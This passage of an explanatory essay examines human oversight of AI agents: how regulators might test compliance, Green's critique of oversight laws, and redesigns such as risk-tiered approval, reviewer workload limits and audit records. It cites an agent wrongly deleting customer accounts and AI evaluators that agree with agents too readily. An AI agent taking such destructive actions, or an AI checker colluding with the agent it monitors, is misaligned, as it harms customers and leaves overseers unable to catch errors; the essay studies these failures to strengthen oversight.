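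Regulators also have to decide what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. An auditor could use a checklist to check whether the system has a stop button and whether reviewers have heard about automation bias. A company could pass this test even if nobody checked anything. Or researchers could watch reviewers supervise a system for a set period and count how many of its errors the reviewers catch. This would be far more informative, but it is expensive and the results might not apply to other workplaces. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test as the AI and the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and testing performance when the results are unclear. They warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count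 as compliant.

The *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard published by Germany's standards body, DIN, may help. It has clauses on testing for automation bias, on overload and on reviewing who does the oversight. DIN says the public consultation ran until 7 October 2026. But the standard is mainly for organizations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it may do little about the quotas and deadlines that employers set.

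AI agents make compliance harder because the same agent might correct a customer's address one minute and delete 40,000 accounts the next. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that Article 14 requires the level of oversight for high-risk agents to vary with each action, and that no existing system for enforcing rules while an agent runs can provide such oversight.

### Can a requirement for oversight do harm?

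Green studied 41 policies, including laws and guidelines, on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by an algorithm, some require human discretion, and some call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. An agency can get around the restriction on solely automated decisions by paying someone to approve everything. People who have discretion often override algorithms when they shouldn't, and the policies that call for meaningful involvement don't define it.

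Green's second objection is that these policies can make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The court was concerned about errors and bias, but allowed judges to consider the scores in sentencing if they used their own discretion and received a list of warnings. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, since there is no reason to use the score if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, the warnings won't make it accurate or fair.

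Oversight can also shift blame from a system to the people overseeing it. After police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief said the technology had not failed, but had also admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time. The case fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, although the officers could have investigated more carefully.

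Green's evidence does not show that all human approval is useless. Much of it concerns predictions a reviewer can't look up, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, whereas the engineer can look up which customers are still paying. The examples also don't show that officials would have rejected these algorithms if the law had not allowed them to rely on human oversight. If officials would have used the algorithms anyway, even a weak reviewer might have prevented some harm.

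Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm for an important decision, it must explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the plan, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. Under a similar rule, a company would have to test whether its engineers catch bad deletions before it could give an agent access to the database. This would put the burden of proof on the manager who wants to use the agent, instead of on whoever doubts the reviewer.

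### Reasons to keep a person involved

One reason to involve a human is contestability, meaning that people can challenge a decision that affects them. A customer who loses her account needs to reach someone who can listen to her explanation and restore the account. This requires a good appeals process, but not a person approving every deletion in advance. Appeals can't fully replace prevention, however. Green notes that many people lack the knowledge or means to request a human review, and that mistakes can be slow to correct.

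People also need someone to hold responsible. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can punish an AI system or make it answer for what it did. But that person could be the manager who set the agent's access and the engineer's workload, rather than the engineer.

The best reason for having a person approve actions in advance is that automated checks may share the agent's errors. Reid and colleagues warn that an AI system used to evaluate agents may make the same kinds of mistakes as the agents, or agree with them too readily. If both the agent and the AI checking it take "inactive" to mean "no longer a customer", the check adds no protection. An engineer who knows how billing works could catch the mistake before anyone loses an account.

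This justifies human review only if people catch what automated checks miss. Anthropic's testers rarely did, but the commands in the test were plainly dangerous, so the testers had little chance to use knowledge that the classifier lacked.

Better AI won't necessarily make the reviewer redundant. Mitchell and colleagues argue that some failures arise because an agent serves people whose needs conflict. The legal department may want old accounts deleted for privacy reasons while sales wants to keep them, and someone has to decide whose request to follow.

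### Redesigning approval

Most redesigns that researchers proposed in 2026 aim to use people's attention more sparingly. Reid and colleagues recommend letting automated rules handle low-risk actions that are easy to undo. People would still review actions that have a large impact, can't be reversed, affect outsiders or are unfamiliar.

The inequality shows why this could make people check more carefully. In the earlier example, one action in 10,000 would destroy two days of a programmer's work, and checking an action was worth about 4 seconds of her time. Suppose an automated screen approves 99% of the safe actions and sends her the rest, along with 90% of the dangerous ones. She would see only about 100 of every 10,000 actions. About one in 112 of those she saw would be dangerous, so each check would be worth about 6 minutes. A tenth of the dangerous actions would run without her seeing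 them, but she would still stop more than before if her chance of catching the others rose by more than a ninth.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent could also finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. This gives the reviewer context that she wouldn't get from separate prompts. If the work involves deleting accounts, the agent would have to mark them and wait for her review, because reviewing them after the deletion could be too late.

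The direct evidence for fewer, more important approvals is limited. Turan's simulation supports this approach, but that result depends on the assumption that reviewers tire. Claude Code users reject far more plans than single actions, though this may be because plans are more often wrong.

Reid and colleagues also propose limiting how many reviews each person does in a given period, with different limits for different levels of risk. When the agents produce more requests than the limits allow, the system would have to slow down, pause the less important agents or bring in more reviewers. US law already limits how many cervical smears one person may examine, so such limits are practical. Nobody has established the right number for agents' actions, but a company could estimate it by finding the workload at which its reviewers start to miss more planted errors.

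Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and rotating people between tasks. The evidence is indirect, such as the finding that hospital staff cleaned their hands more reliably after longer breaks between shifts. Breaks should help if reviewers miss dangers because they are tired. They will help less if reviewers have learned that nearly every request is safe, because reviewers will still believe this after a break. Rotation could also preserve skills if people spend some of the time working without AI. But an engineer who has just rotated in may not know what "inactive" means in this database.

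Another proposal is to separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits from approval. Mitchell and colleagues would also remove productivity targets that discourage careful review. The best field evidence comes from Gujarat, where pollution auditors reported far more truthfully once factories no longer chose and paid them, although the reform changed several other things. Separation has a disadvantage when reviewing an AI agent's work, because the person who requested the work knows best what she meant. She could reasonably be the only reviewer when a mistake would harm only her own files. For a deletion from a shared database, the company could also require approval from someone who doesn't have to meet her deadline.

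Reviewers could also write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Green cites experiments in which people worked better with algorithms when they made a preliminary decision first. The engineer could write down what makes an account safe to delete, then check the agent's list against those criteria. But Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their overreliance, so an employer may have to require this step.

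Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several of these measures. Their case rests on earlier research about automation, and they have not tested the combination.

### What an organization would have to record

An ordinary approval log records who approved an action and when. To show that its reviewers are a safeguard, an organization would need evidence for each step in the argument that they are one, and for the conclusion itself.

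| What it has to show | What it would record |
|---|---|
| Dangerous actions reach a reviewer | Every consequential action the agent took, including those that ran without approval, and whether a reviewer saw the ones that later proved harmful |
| Reviewers examine them | Which evidence the reviewer opened, how long the review took, and how many other requests she handled that day |
| Reviewers recognise the danger | The catch rate on realistic test cases during ordinary work, and the number of false alarms |
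| Reviewers can stop the action | Whether the action stopped after an objection, how quickly, and whether a manager overruled the reviewer |
| The system is safer as a result | Which dangerous actions reviewers stopped that automated checks had allowed, and whether the agent received wider access because a person was reviewing it |

Several of these measures are as ambiguous on their own as an approval rate. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for combinations, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when the actions become more complex. Even these patterns might mean that reviewers have become faster, so the organization also needs to know how many dangers they catch.

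Reid and colleagues recommend testing reviewers with synthetic failures and with real past cases. For the real cases, the organization would first have someone with enough time and resources establish the right answers, then measure how many of the problems reviewers catch under their normal workload. If reviewers catch 70% with plenty of time but only 20% on an ordinary day, the organization should change their working conditions before sending them on another training course.

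An organization that uses both automated checks and human reviewers should record how many dangerous actions the reviewers stop after the automated checks miss them. Suppose the automated check stops 89 of 100 dangerous test actions, and reviewers stop five of the remaining 11. The overall catch rate rises by only five percentage points, but the number of dangerous actions that get through falls by nearly half, from 11 to six. If reviewers stop none of the 11, the test provides no evidence that they make the system safer.

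Collecting these records is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and a manager could use them for purposes other than improving oversight. Engineers could also fake some of the measures, for example by leaving a request open for two minutes before approving it.
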